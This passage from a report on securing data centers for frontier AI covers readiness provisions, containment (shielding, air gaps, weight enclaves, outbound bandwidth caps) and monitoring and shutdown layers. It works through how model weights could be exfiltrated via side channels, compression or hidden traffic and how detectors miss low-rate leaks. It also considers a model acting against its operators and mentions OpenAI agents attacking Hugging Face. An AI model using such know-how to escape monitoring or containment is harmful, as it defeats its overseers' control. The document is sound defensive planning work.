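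A builder can still choose which rooms might one day hold a dangerous model and keep unvetted people and parts out of them from the first day. An owner can discard a suspect server when it is next due for replacement, but can't easily do the same with walls and floors. A hall that ordinary tenants have used for five years therefore has a mild version of the embassy's problem.

### Power stations built to capture carbon later

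A capture-ready power station is built so that equipment for capturing carbon dioxide can be added later. Governments have required this industrial-scale readiness provision since 2009.

Under the European Union's *Special Provisions for Combustion Plants*, operators of new plants of 300 megawatts or more had to assess whether suitable storage sites for carbon dioxide existed, whether they could transport the gas, and whether adding capture equipment was technically and economically feasible. If all three conditions were met, they had to set aside space for the equipment. England and Wales went further. The UK Government and Welsh Government's *Decarbonisation Readiness* (2021) explains that developers of large plants had to show that a retrofit was feasible within the plant's lifetime to get planning consent.

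Compliance was cheap. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Decarbonisation Readiness* (2023) estimates that an assessment for a large project cost £25,000 to £35,000. In its case studies, the extra land cost less than 0.5 percent of a retrofit's capital cost. Only two to four British projects a year had needed an assessment since 2018.

Nobody seems to have published a count of capture-ready stations that went on to capture carbon, but the number is probably close to zero. In 2017 the European Commission listed 29 feasibility assessments in seven countries and noted a lack of positive results. Its *Implementation of Directive 2009/31/EC on the Geological Storage of Carbon Dioxide* (2019) reported the same thing. *From capture ready to capture committed*, by the consultancy Carbon Direct, concludes that such plants "rarely deliver." According to Power Magazine, there were 93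 carbon capture projects in power and heat worldwide as of October 2025, including both new plants and retrofits, and most were still in development.

Land was rarely the obstacle to carbon capture retrofits. They also needed pipelines, storage sites and a government willing to make emissions expensive or pay for capture. Carbon Direct blames policy and market signals that were too weak or never came. A data center owner could make the same mistake by reserving space for a protected hall while no supplier sells suitable chips and nobody has vetted the staff.

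The provision could have been worthwhile even though few conversions followed, just as fire insurance can be worth buying for people who never have a fire. European operators kept setting aside land after their assessments had come out negative and the law no longer required it, which suggests they thought the option was worth its small cost.

IEAGHG, a research program on cutting greenhouse gas emissions, found that the essential provisions are space, access and a route to storage, and that these cost relatively little. It expected few larger early investments to pay off unless the retrofit came soon after the plant opened. The British department adds that wide pipe racks let a crew lay new pipes beside the old ones and avoid a long shutdown. For a data center, this favors leaving empty space and clear routes over partly installing equipment that may be obsolete before anyone needs it.

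Preparing a site for later additions also doesn't guarantee that they will be quick. Carbon Direct estimates that adding carbon capture to a prepared plant in a good location takes 18 to 24 months, three to four times the SL5 Task Force's target. If a protection for model weights took that long even with the space and conduit in place, the builder would have to install it during construction or accept the delay.

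The British rule had a loophole too. About three-quarters of the new gas capacity that won long-term contracts from 2017 to 2021 came from units below the 300-megawatt threshold. In one auction, seven units were between 299 and 299.9 megawatts. The department thought paperwork was probably not why developers stayed below the threshold, since plants that run only at times of high demand are poor candidates for carbon capture and would have failed the feasibility test. If a readiness rule applied only to data centers above a certain size, developers could likewise build just below it.

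England has since replaced the rule, though the old requirements continue in Wales. The Environment Agency's *Decarbonisation readiness in environmental permit applications* (2025) covers applications from February 28, 2026. The department's 2023 plan removed the size threshold and let developers prepare for burning hydrogen instead of capturing carbon. It also required operators to review their preparations every two years and made losing control of the reserved space a breach of the permit.

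Under the same plan, hydrogen-ready plants built from 2030 must have equipment that can burn pure hydrogen from the day they open. Manufacturers expect to sell it by then for at most about 10 percent more than ordinary equipment. Builders will then install during construction what they previously only had to prepare for, because the equipment's price and availability will have changed. Data center owners should expect similar changes in what they need to build in, and each order for a new generation of chips is a good time to ask the five questions again.

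## Containment: walls, shielding, network isolation and limits on outgoing data

Containment means keeping the weights, and any model that acts against its operators, inside a boundary the operators control. The table lists the main features roughly in the order a builder deals with them. The classes come from applying the five-question test to a building that may later host a model valuable enough for a state to spend years trying to steal it. A builder with a different design basis could reasonably classify some features differently.

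| Feature | What it mainly stops | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Site and setback | Vehicle bombs, antennas close to the walls | Install at construction |
| Continuous walls, floor and ceiling | Break-ins, hidden cables, eavesdropping | Install at construction |
| Emissions shielding around a room | Radio and power-line signals that carry data out | Install at construction |
| Emissions shielding around a rack | The same signals, closer to their source | Wait for the next chips |
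| Controlled entrances | Intruders who follow staff in, drives carried out | Readiness provision |
| Vetted crews and permanent components | Devices planted in the structure | Install at construction |
| Separate zones | Attacks through a neighboring tenant's equipment | Readiness provision |
| Air-gapped network | Remote hacking, a model reaching the internet | Readiness provision |
| Inner enclave for the weights | Access by most staff and most software | Readiness provision |
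| Outbound bandwidth cap | Bulk copying of the weights | Readiness provision |

### Site, setback and walls

Setback is the distance between a building and the nearest place where a stranger can stand or park. Blast waves and radio signals weaken quickly with distance. In open air, doubling the distance to an antenna cuts the power it receives to a quarter. An owner can add fences and cameras later but can't move the building or easily buy land that a neighbor has built on.

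On a campus, good setback may cost almost nothing, because whoever lays out the 17 buildings at PORTS-Pike could put the one most likely to hold the strongest model farthest from public roads. Thiergart and colleagues say little about setback in their draft SL5 standard, but they set alarm response times, which affect the layout. Guards have 5 minutes to respond if sensitive material sits in the open and 15 minutes if it is locked in approved containers. Weights on running servers are more like material in the open than locked material, so the guards probably need a post on the site.

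The SL5 draft takes its rules for walls from the US government's standards for rooms that hold classified intelligence. It bans windows unless a safety code requires them. Walls must muffle sound, and every opening for power, air or fire suppression must preserve the barrier. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, an early and detailed case for capping outgoing data, goes further by proposing a building with a single entrance for people, electricity and data cables, and thick concrete everywhere else.

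AI equipment makes such a barrier harder to build. A secure office needs a few cables and an air duct, while a hall of 100-kilowatt racks needs heavy power feeds and large cooling pipes, all of which can carry signals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveys ways to smuggle data past a data center's monitored cables. In one experiment it cites, researchers used ultrasound to send about 17 million bits a second through 6 centimeters of steel. Cooling water can carry both sound and electrical signals.

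MIRI suggests letting the water fall through air inside a plastic tank, so that no continuous column of water crosses the boundary. A crew could add the tank later if the builder left room for it and brought the pipes through the wall in one or two places. Finishing a floor barrier later would be much harder, because the crew would have to move every rack to reach the floor.

### Emissions shielding

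Electronics give off radio waves and disturb their power lines, and both effects can reveal what the electronics are doing. An intruder's software can also produce such signals on purpose. MIRI cites researchers who used ordinary memory chips to transmit 100,000 bits a second through 15 centimeters of concrete. Thiergart and colleagues worry that an advanced model could learn to send data this way by itself.

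The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the most that any such channel can carry:

capacity = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

B is the width of the frequency range the signal occupies, S is the signal's power at the receiver, and N is the power of the background noise. Shielding reduces S, and jamming (deliberately broadcasting noise) raises N. To limit a signal one billion hertz wide to 1,000 bits a second, the defender has to make it about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise.

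The SL5 draft requires 100 decibels of shielding around racks that handle the weights, which cuts a signal's power by a factor of 10 billion. That is a wide margin in theory, but in practice the openings for air, power and fiber are the weak points, and MIRI warns that an AI rack needs a lot of all three.

Harris and Harris think good shielding can't be added after a data center is built, while MIRI's survey makes the best case that it can. The survey describes sheet-metal enclosures, jammers, power filters and sensors around a group of eight racks. It estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000, or about 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the cost of the racks.

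Those figures come from three weeks of desk research and assume mass production for data centers worldwide. They leave out guards and inspections, and nobody has built a prototype. MIRI was also working on a different problem, checking that a country keeps an AI treaty. A country that cheats loses if inspectors catch it once, so the defense only has to make cheating risky, but someone stealing weights may not care about being caught afterward.

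The MIRI design also tolerates leaks of a few thousand bits a second. At 5,000 bits a second, 2 terabytes of weights would take about a century to leak, but a 256-bit encryption key would take a twentieth of a second. Retrofitted shielding could therefore protect the weights in an existing hall but not the keys and research secrets stored beside them.

If a hall is likely to need SL5, the builder should shield the room while the walls are open during construction. For other halls, it is probably better to wait and buy shielded racks with a later generation of chips. Thiergart and colleagues haven't yet decided whether those racks need the full 100 decibels of shielding, which is another reason to wait.

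### Entrances, building crews and components

A mantrap is a small room between two doors that can't both be open at once, so nobody can slip in behind an authorized person. The SL5 draft requires one at every entrance to a protected zone. Racks also have to come in, and a mantrap large enough for them is hard to fit into a finished corridor, so the builder should leave floor space beside each future entrance, including the loading door.

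Redwood Research proposes that nothing except people should ever leave the hall, and that guards should search and scan everyone who does. Old chips then can't leave intact, so the hall needs space, easily overlooked in the plans, to store or destroy each generation of them.

Thiergart and colleagues give no specific rules for vetting construction workers, which is surprising given that the Soviets hid listening devices in the US embassy in Moscow while it was being built. They are more thorough about equipment, recommending that buyers keep an inventory of suppliers, X-ray and test critical parts, and check a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery. IAPS wants the US Commerce Department to map data center supply chains and discourage companies from buying components from China.

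Checking a sample works well against widespread tampering and badly against a single planted device. If a fraction p of the machines have been altered and inspectors always recognize an altered one, the chance of finding at least one among n machines is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5 percent of machines have been tampered with, inspectors need to open 59 machines for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that was. But a spy agency trying to steal one company's model weights would probably prefer to plant a single device, and opening 59 servers in a hall of 500 would miss it 88 percent of the time.

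The permanent parts, including concrete, conduit, switchgear and pipes, deserve most of the vetting effort, as they did at the embassy. The builder should also photograph the walls of a protected hall before workers close them up, because no one can make that record afterward.

### Zones, the air gap and the inner enclave

The SL5 draft splits a site into Red Zones, where protected information may be present, and Black Zones, which have no network path to it. A commercial tenant's hall could be a Black Zone in the same building. But the zones may share power, cooling and fire suppression, and the draft doesn't specify how far the owner must separate these systems. Giving one hall its own pipes and power feeds is a small addition to the plans for a new building, but doing so in a running building could mean shutting down neighboring tenants' equipment.

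The network inside the Red Zones is air-gapped from the internet and the company's ordinary systems. It can still cover several sites, joined by encrypted links. Each link passes through two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. All equipment is wired, and nobody may bring in a wireless device.

A real air gap would probably have stopped the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, but keeping one intact is difficult. Many data center operators already separate the controls for cooling and power from their other networks. Uptime Institute's *Real-time telemetry requires modern, flexible cybersecurity* (2026) reports that USB drives, software interfaces and remote-access portals often bridge these gaps for maintenance and reporting.

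After a data center is disconnected from outside networks, finding everything that no longer works can take months. Chillers, batteries and switchgear may depend on remote connections to their manufacturers. The builder can prepare by buying equipment that runs without such connections and by setting aside a room for incoming data. Under the SL5 draft, all outside data stays in a physically separate staging area until it passes screening. Thiergart and colleagues concede that even the best available screening fails against sophisticated attackers, so an air-gapped model could still take in poisoned data.

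The draft adds a smaller boundary, called a weight enclave, inside the air-gapped network. It holds only the systems that need the weights for training, inference, fine-tuning and studying how a model works internally. Those systems run only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody may write code interactively there. Experiments that a model designs run outside the enclave, in confined environments on the wider protected network.

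Giving one hall separate cable routes and a lockable room for its network equipment keeps isolation by rack, room or building possible. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends developing a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and do all the computing on them internally. A module that worked at frontier scale could make the enclave much smaller, and an owner may then regret having shielded whole rooms. Nobody has built one yet, so a builder pouring concrete in 2027 can't count on it.

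### How a cap on outgoing data works

A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, far more than most secrets, such as passwords, and far more than the model's answers. The operator can therefore cap outbound bandwidth, physically limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The cap leaves enough capacity for answers, but copying the full weights would take too long, even for an intruder who controlled every computer inside.

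Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits, so a copy takes about 18.5 days to send at 10 megabits a second and about five years at 100 kilobits a second. At 4 bytes (32 bits) per token, the slower line can still carry about 3,000 tokens a second, or 270 million a day. If 1,000 researchers shared that, each could receive about 200,000 words a day, which is more than anyone is likely to read.

A public service needs to send out much more data. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the average user receives ten pages of text a day. A service with 100 million such users sends out about 2.7 terabytes a day. A link that large could carry a 2-terabyte model out in 18 hours. Using the whole link would cut off every customer, but a thief who hid the copy in 1 percent of the traffic could finish in 75 days.

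Limits on outgoing data also constrain internal research when AI agents do most of it. If 20,000 agents shared a 100-kilobit-per-second line, each could send about one token every six seconds. Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping the model's intermediate reasoning inside the enclave and sending out only results, or short plans that weaker models outside can carry out.

### Compressing the answers and compressing the weights

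Operators can compress what a model sends. Redwood Research proposes putting copies of a weak model, one whose theft the company could tolerate, on both sides of the boundary. The strong model's output can then be sent as only the information the weak model wouldn't have predicted. In an optimistic case, this takes 0.1 bits per token instead of 32. The hypothetical service with 100 million users would send out about 8 gigabytes a day, and stealing 2 terabytes over its link would take at least 240 days.

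In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) compressed a response to about 3 percent of its original size by asking the model for a shorter version and then encoding it. That would cut the service's outgoing data to about 80 gigabytes a day, enough for a thief to take the weights in 25 days.

In a far more extreme test, a small model attempted a problem, asked a large model ten yes-or-no questions, which yield ten bits in total, and tried again. On problems that only stronger models had solved at first, the small model then got 23 to 72 percent right on easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones. But on many of the tests it did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, and on a set of competition mathematics problems it got 11 percent right alone and 7 percent with the large model's help. Much of the gain came from reconsidering the problem, so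 an operator shouldn't plan on running a public service that sends out only ten bits per answer.

Thieves can also compress the weights they steal. Brown and colleagues shrank a small model's weights 16-fold, and it lost only 1.6 percent in accuracy on a standard knowledge test. The thief would have to train the restored model a little more, but this would cost far less than training from scratch. Brown and colleagues believe 100-fold compression is possible and that larger models may compress even better. Their evidence for larger models is weaker, since it comes partly from how closely the compressed weights match the originals rather than from how well the restored model works.

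| Cap | Text it can carry, tokens a second | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Compressed 16-fold | Compressed 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megabits a second | 310,000 | 18.5 days | 28 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 100 kilobits a second | 3,100 | 5 years | 4 months | 18.5 days |
| 1 kilobit a second | 31 | 507 years | 32 years | 5 years |

A slow theft also gives the defender more chances to notice. Brown and colleagues model this with a fixed probability of detection each day. If that probability is 1 percent, a thief who needs five years has practically no chance of finishing, one who needs four months succeeds about 31 percent of the time, and one who needs 18.5 days succeeds 83 percent of the time. The same 100-kilobit cap could therefore be nearly perfect or nearly useless, depending on how small a useful copy of the weights can be.

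Better training methods make this worse, because they let developers get the same capability from smaller models. An operator should therefore set the cap from the smallest copy worth stealing:

cap = size of the smallest useful copy ÷ time for which it must stay secret

If a 2-terabyte model must stay secret for two years and a thief can compress it 100-fold, the cap on outgoing data is about 2,500 bits a second, or 80 tokens a second. This would be enough for a small team asking careful questions, but not for a research department. Thiergart and colleagues don't give a figure for the cap, and say that a company needs other protections if its model isn't much larger than the data it has to send out.

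### What a cap can't stop

Research secrets are much smaller than weights. A 100-kilobit-per-second line can transmit a page of source code in less than a second, and Thiergart points out that a valuable training method may be only a couple of lines long. RAND adds that an engineer can memorize a model's architecture and leave with it. Because bandwidth limits can't stop such small leaks, the air gap and personnel checks have to protect these secrets.

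Checking the outputs helps only partly. *Inference verification* recomputes a response to check whether the server altered it to hide data. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes a test that operators can run after every response, with a fixed limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Some attackers who sent only a few hundredths of a bit per token escaped detection over 250 responses. At 0.03 bits per token, stealing the weights through a 100-kilobit-per-second line would take thousands of years, but stealing a 256-bit key would take only about 8,500 tokens.

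An intruder, or the model itself, could also do harm without taking the weights out of the data center. Redwood Research notes that someone who took over the servers could run the model there unsupervised. That is less bad than losing the weights, because an operator who notices can still shut the servers down.

The cap on outgoing data also depends on the walls. If the room leaks 100,000 bits a second through its concrete, as in the memory-chip experiment, a thief who uses both the leak and a cable capped at the same rate can take out data at twice the cap.

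Even so, limiting outgoing data is worth a lot for what it costs. A Redwood Research writer, who disclaims any security expertise, estimated a 25 percent chance that it would cheaply force thieves to break in physically and a 60 percent chance that it would at least be a useful line of defense. Anthropic already lists controls on outgoing bandwidth among its protections against non-state attackers, which shows that a milder version is compatible with selling a model to the public.

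### Why the number of exits matters

The device that limits outgoing data is small, and an operator could install it in an afternoon, but it works only if every outgoing path passes through it. In an ordinary data center, data may also leave through backup lines, maintenance connections, building controls and links to other halls. To limit all of these, a crew would have to find them and then reroute them while the facility is running.

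Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates the cost of tapping a data center's network links. Taps copy traffic for inspection and don't limit it, but they face the same problem of coverage as limits on outgoing data. Tapping the links between a data center and the outside would cost less than 0.01 percent of the facility's price, while tapping the links inside would cost about 0.2 to 1.5 percent. For a $5 billion data center, that is under $500,000 compared with $10 million to $75 million.

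The builder should therefore bring all outside connections for each hall into one room, and leave space and power there for limiters and independent monitors. The owner can then choose the cap on outgoing data years later, once the size of the model is known. Redwood Research also suggests making incoming cables physically one-way, so that a hall can receive large amounts of data without creating another route for data to leave.

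### RAND's secure inference data center

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a building used only to run models that are already trained. RAND calls it a secure inference data center and aims for SL5. The design has three main parts.

- Partitioning divides the system into separate compartments, so that a break-in to one doesn't open the rest.
- Data diodes connect the compartments. A data diode is a link that physically carries data in one direction only, for example a fiber with a transmitter at one end and just a receiver at the other.
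- Formal methods, meaning mathematical proofs about a design, show that the rules for moving data between compartments do what they should. Everything is built for its purpose, with as few features as possible, down to the circuits.

A service has to receive questions and send answers, so a design like this presumably uses a separate one-way link for each. An intruder then can't use the incoming link to get data out. The outgoing link still has to carry answers, and a diode alone doesn't limit how much data passes through it, so that link needs a bandwidth cap too. The proofs also apply only to the extent that the delivered hardware matches the design.

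RAND says that operators can build such a center today with proven technologies. Its design has limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, which RAND says prevent general use. The design is therefore compatible with Nevo's 2025 claim that no existing facility or plan could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and wants detailed design and prototyping to start now.

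Comer and Young made similar choices in their March exercise, including intermittent service that can tolerate delay. A military analyst might accept an answer an hour later, but a company selling a coding assistant could not.

The SL5 draft is for an AI company that is still developing its models. Its enclaves can be used to train models as well as run them, and staff can add new code after testing and signing it. This flexibility makes the design more useful but harder to secure, because an attacker could use any update to bring in something malicious.

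A secure inference center also can't protect a model before it arrives. If a state copies the weights during training, the center will protect only the developer's copy. Nevo proposes small inference-only pilots partly as a place to move models in an emergency, if they are found after training to be dangerous. This makes sense if nobody has stolen the model yet, but a developer that expects to train a dangerous model needs to secure the training hall too.

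The RAND design is a better template for one small hall, while the SL5 draft is more useful for planning a campus. Both require few exits, separate cable routes and a room that outsiders have never entered, so a builder can provide these without choosing between the two.

### Training spread over several sites

Developers sometimes want to train one model across several data centers because no single site has enough power. The chips have to combine their updates to the model many times an hour, and each exchange can be about as large as the model itself. With a cap of 100 kilobits per second between sites, one 2-terabyte exchange would take five years.

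The SL5 draft keeps each weight enclave inside a single facility and forbids direct network connections between enclaves at different sites. Anything too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted drives. A daily courier can carry enough data, since 2 terabytes a day equals a continuous 185 megabits per second. But the sites would exchange training updates once a day instead of many times an hour, and nobody has shown that a frontier model trains well that way. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the sites could do reinforcement learning separately and combine their results daily, though they call this speculative.

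Couriers add their own risk, since each trip takes a complete set of valuable data outside the walls. An encrypted link avoids the trips, but the draft lists as one of its three main open questions whether any long-distance link can withstand the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in series. If one can, the rule could be relaxed.

A large campus avoids much of the conflict. The draft seems to allow an enclave's traffic to cross between buildings in hardened, alarmed conduit, and a site with gigawatts of power may not need to be linked to a distant one. A builder can lay empty conduit between neighboring halls while the ground is open. Developers that already plan to train across states have no equally cheap way to prepare, and would have to choose between SL5 as drafted and their training plans.

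### What isolation costs the people inside

Critics object that these measures slow research too much. Even Thiergart partly agreed in 2025, warning that the strict compartments typical of US government programs would reduce productivity at AI companies too much to be practical. Few leading engineers would move to the desert to work beside a data center. The rules in an enclave also slow work. If a training run fails at night, nobody can log in and try a fix, because all code must be tested and signed first.

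Under the SL5 draft, most staff needn't move, because they can work from protected offices in cities such as San Francisco, connected by encrypted links. Only work that touches the weights happens in the enclave, and researchers can still write and test code quickly outside it. Redwood Research suggests putting servers for heavy internal users next to the enclave, so that large results can stay on a local network. Nevo argues that having the option of SL5 doesn't slow anyone down until a company uses it.

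Nevo's reply is the strongest for someone deciding what to build, because conduit, floor space and a well-planned network take up none of researchers' time. It doesn't settle what happens when the company has to switch protection on. The city offices are a weaker answer than they look, because they depend on the same long-distance links that may not be secure enough.

No published trial has measured how much isolation slows research. If it slowed a company's research by 10 percent, the company would fall about five weeks behind each year. That delay would do far less harm than losing the model to a rival state, but it would still hurt the company if domestic competitors didn't accept the same delay. If isolation halved research speed, many companies would probably find reasons to leave the dangerous model in the ordinary hall. One of Nevo's pilots could measure the slowdown at low cost by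 having a research team work under enclave rules for a few months while a similar team worked without them.

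## Monitoring and shutdown systems

A cap on outgoing data slows a thief down, but this helps only if the operator notices the theft and can stop it. An operator also has to be able to notice and stop a model that acts against it. In July 2026, OpenAI did not know about its agents' attack on Hugging Face until afterward. Most monitoring is software, which a company can write or buy at any time. But the software needs data from cables and power feeds, its records need safe storage, and a stop command has to reach a working switch.

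### What ordinary standards leave out

*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, compares widely used security standards with a data center that one company owns and uses to train frontier models. The standards are mostly written for networks where traffic crosses a guarded edge and a firewall or similar device can inspect it there. In a training cluster, most traffic runs between the chips, in enormous volumes. According to the analysis, the inspection points the standards rely on "simply don't exist" in those links, and ordinary monitoring tools may be too slow for that traffic.

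The finding comes from comparing standards with typical designs, so it doesn't show how often attackers use the gap. But it means a builder could meet every ordinary standard and still have no way to observe the data passing between the chips.

Version 0.1 of the SL5 draft, by Thiergart and colleagues, requires tamper-evident logs of the checks on which software the chips are running. It has no requirements of its own for general audit logs, the management network or an emergency shutoff. The draft leaves ordinary controls for later versions, but parts of monitoring and shutdown systems also take a long time to put in place.

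### Tap points on network links

On optical fiber, a tap can be a passive splitter, a piece of glass that copies the traffic by diverting some of the light. It has no software and needs no power. Copper cables need electronics that read and resend the signal, or a switch chip with an extra output. Cankaya expects either approach to require the manufacturer's help and at least a year of work before production starts. The table summarizes Cankaya's estimates, with costs as a share of the whole data center.

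| Links | What a tap can record | Cost | Main obstacle later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside connections | Requests, answers, administrators' sessions | Under 0.01% | Finding every path |
| Storage network | Which models and data the chips load, and when they save copies | 0.3–0.5% | Fiber that loses too much light |
| Optical links between groups of chips | Samples of the shared calculations | 0.2–1.5% | Fiber type, and too much traffic to record in full |
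| Copper links inside racks | The densest traffic between chips | No estimate | Needs the manufacturer |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also describes taps as very difficult for single chips but possible at the server level or above.

Copper links are becoming more important, because some NVIDIA racks already use copper to join 72 chips and larger groups are coming. Google's pods can hold more than 9,000 chips. Cankaya points out that if the only internal taps were on the links between pods, an entire frontier training run could finish without sending any data through a tap.

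The builder can make taps easier to add later by using single-mode fiber and by putting the storage, chip-to-chip and outside networks on separate cables. Single-mode fiber, which has a narrow core, is much better suited to taps than multimode fiber, and the industry is moving to it anyway. Multimode fiber has a wide core and uses cheaper lasers, but it can't easily lose the light that a splitter diverts, and no suitable amplifier exists for it. Some data centers combine the three networks, so an inspector has to trust the switches' labels to tell the traffic apart.

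### Power meters on each rack

Computing takes electricity, so a rack's power record shows the most computation it could have done. Suppose an operator says that two 100-kilowatt racks are idle, but someone is using them for an undeclared job. In a 100-megawatt building, those racks draw 0.2 percent of the power. A building meter accurate to half a percent would miss them, but a meter on each rack would show at once that they were drawing power.

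Power readings are weak evidence of what kind of work chips are doing. A permitted job and a forbidden one can draw similar amounts of power, and newer chips do more computation with each kilowatt-hour. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns of a related difficulty in data centers that mix older, less efficient chips with newer ones, or AI chips with other kinds. An operator therefore needs an accurate list of the chips in each rack to interpret the readings.

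Operators can add meters later, but they can't recover readings from the years before. Building monitoring and control systems early also speeds up the tests before a data center opens, which is why ASHRAE, an engineering society for heating and cooling, advises it. ASHRAE adds that owners often treat measurement plans as almost an afterthought.

### Protected logs and separate monitoring machines

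An intruder who controls a server can usually delete its logs. Servers therefore need to send their logs, as events happen, to storage they can't alter. A one-way data diode suits this well because it lets the servers send logs but gives them no path back to change them. The storage should also prevent anyone, including administrators, from overwriting logs until a set date.

*AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), divides an AI data center into four zones. The management zone contains the job scheduler (the program that assigns work to the chips), logging, monitoring and server configuration tools. Grouping these together is convenient for administrators, but someone who took over the whole zone could start a job and erase the evidence. A data center designed for the possibility of a hostile model needs to keep its log store in a separate room, with its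 own administrators and no shared passwords.

The size of the room needed to store a site's output depends on what the operator keeps. Cankaya estimates that a 200,000-GPU site serving the public sends out about 600 gigabits a second, because the usual format adds about 250 bytes of extra data to each token. Recording all of it would take 6.5 petabytes a day, or 195 petabytes a month. Keeping only the text, at 4 bytes per token, would take about 100 terabytes a day, or about 3 petabytes a month.

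Software that reads the logs for signs of trouble should also run on separate machines, because an intruder who takes over a server could switch off any monitor running on it. If monitoring used 2 percent of a 10-megawatt hall's power, it would need 200 kilowatts, or two dense racks with their cooling. An operator who has already filled the hall may have no room for them.

### The management network

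Nearly every server contains a second, much smaller computer called a baseboard management controller. Administrators use it to turn the server on or off, update its built-in software and check its temperature, even when the main operating system has crashed. The management network connects these controllers, usually along with the equipment that configures the network itself.

The Foundation for American Innovation calls this layer a "blast radius multiplier" because one break-in can spread through the whole cluster. Guo and Tomlinson cite known flaws in the controllers, including leaked passwords, insecure remote access and ways to move from a controller into its server. Lava Labs' list of ten AI data center risks, reported by SecurityWeek, includes insecure management networks and insecure facility controls.

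The US National Security Agency's *Performing Out-of-Band Network Management* (2020) describes two ways to separate management traffic from other traffic. An operator can send it through a virtual tunnel over shared cables or build a physically separate network. The separate network is safer for a building that may later host a hostile model. The tunnel is cheaper, but it depends on switches that also carry the workload's traffic, and a model that took over those switches might reach the controllers or block the operator's commands.

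The Foundation for American Innovation recommends treating the management network as Tier 0, the most sensitive class of system. This means having few administrators, tightly controlling access and carefully vetting whoever supplies the controllers' software. Running the management network on separate cables doesn't isolate it if an administrator's laptop also connects to the other network.

### Stopping a model at four layers

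An operator can stop a model by ending its job, switching off its servers, cutting its network links or cutting its power.

| Layer | How the operator stops it | Software involved | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | The scheduler ends the program | Scheduler and management network | Programs hidden from the scheduler |
| Server | The management controller turns the machine off | Controller software and management network | Copies on other servers |
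| Network | A person unplugs the outside links | None | The model, cut off from the outside |
| Power | A person opens the breakers that feed the racks | None, if the breakers ignore remote commands | Copies in other buildings |

The job and server layers are fast and precise, so they suit everyday problems. Server controllers work independently of the main operating system, but they still run software and rely on a network. Only the network and power layers can be fully independent of software that a model might influence.

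Cutting the utility supply doesn't stop the servers, because batteries and generators take over. The emergency-stop breakers therefore have to sit between the batteries and the racks. The monitoring machines and log store need a different feed, so they keep working after the hall loses power. Cutting power also wipes the chips' working memory, which may hold evidence, so an operator who has time should disconnect the network first.

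The SL5 draft requires two people to approve sensitive operations, but it repeats NIST's warning that this rule can be risky when safety requires an immediate response. A sensible arrangement would let any one guard or engineer shut down a hall but require two people to restart it. One person could then use the shutdown control for sabotage, which is a reason to give each hall its own breakers instead of one switch for the whole campus.

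### What an abrupt stop costs

Training systems already survive frequent interruptions. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites Meta's count of 419 interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, while training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs. Developers limit the lost work by regularly saving the model's current state as a checkpoint and restarting from the latest one. Checkpoints would limit the work lost in a deliberate shutdown too, but each contains a complete copy of the weights, so checkpoint storage needs as much protection as the model.

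The 10-megawatt facility that Stojkovic and colleagues modeled loses about $130,000 in hardware value for each idle day. A 1-gigawatt site with the same equipment would lose $13 million a day. If the site saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes and takes an hour to restart, an average stop wastes 15 minutes of work plus the hour of restarting, which together cost about $680,000. If a sudden power cut kept the site idle for a full day, the stop would cost nearly twenty times as much.

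If a theft of the weights would do $1 billion of harm and a stop would prevent it, the shorter stop is worth making when the chance of a theft in progress is above about 1 in 1,500. The day-long stop is worth making when that chance is above about 1 in 77. False alarms matter more than any single stop, since one a week would cost $35 million a year with the shorter stop and about $680 million with the day-long stop.

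Interrupting service to the public costs more. In Cankaya's example, a 256-GPU unit earns $100,000 a day. At that rate, a 200,000-GPU site would earn about $78 million a day. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that lost computing time complicates decisions about containing an attack. Staff will hesitate to use the only independent switch if they know it stops everything. Dividing the power and network by hall makes a stop cheaper and therefore more likely.

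### Checking an agreement from outside

Governments may one day agree to limit AI development, and each would want to check that the others comply. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests that auditors could receive anonymized usage reports from the largest data centers and inspectors could check the chips on site against those reports. Researchers have recently studied whether inspectors could collect such evidence without trusting the operator or learning its secrets.

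The simplest measure is joint monitoring of the data center's perimeter, including every chip that enters or leaves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates this as highly feasible within two years. Existing fences and cameras would probably be enough if both sides could monitor them, although inspectors would more likely install their own cameras inside.

Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway for existing sites that would record everything crossing the outside connections. It works as follows:

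1. The gateway computes a hash of each piece of traffic. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data and doesn't reveal the contents.
2. The gateway sends only the hashes to the inspectors. A passive splitter on that line gives the operator a copy, so the operator can check that nothing else is leaving.
3. The operator keeps the original data.
4. Later, the inspectors pick hashes at random. The operator must supply the matching data to a secure computing cluster, which reruns the work and reports whether it matches what the operator declared.

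As with inspecting delivered servers, random checks are good at catching widespread cheating but likely to miss a single case. If an operator has misreported one record in 1,000, 3,200 checks will find at least one false record 96 percent of the time, however many records there are. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes similar sampling, with the reruns on several different trusted machines so that a flaw in one machine can't determine the result.

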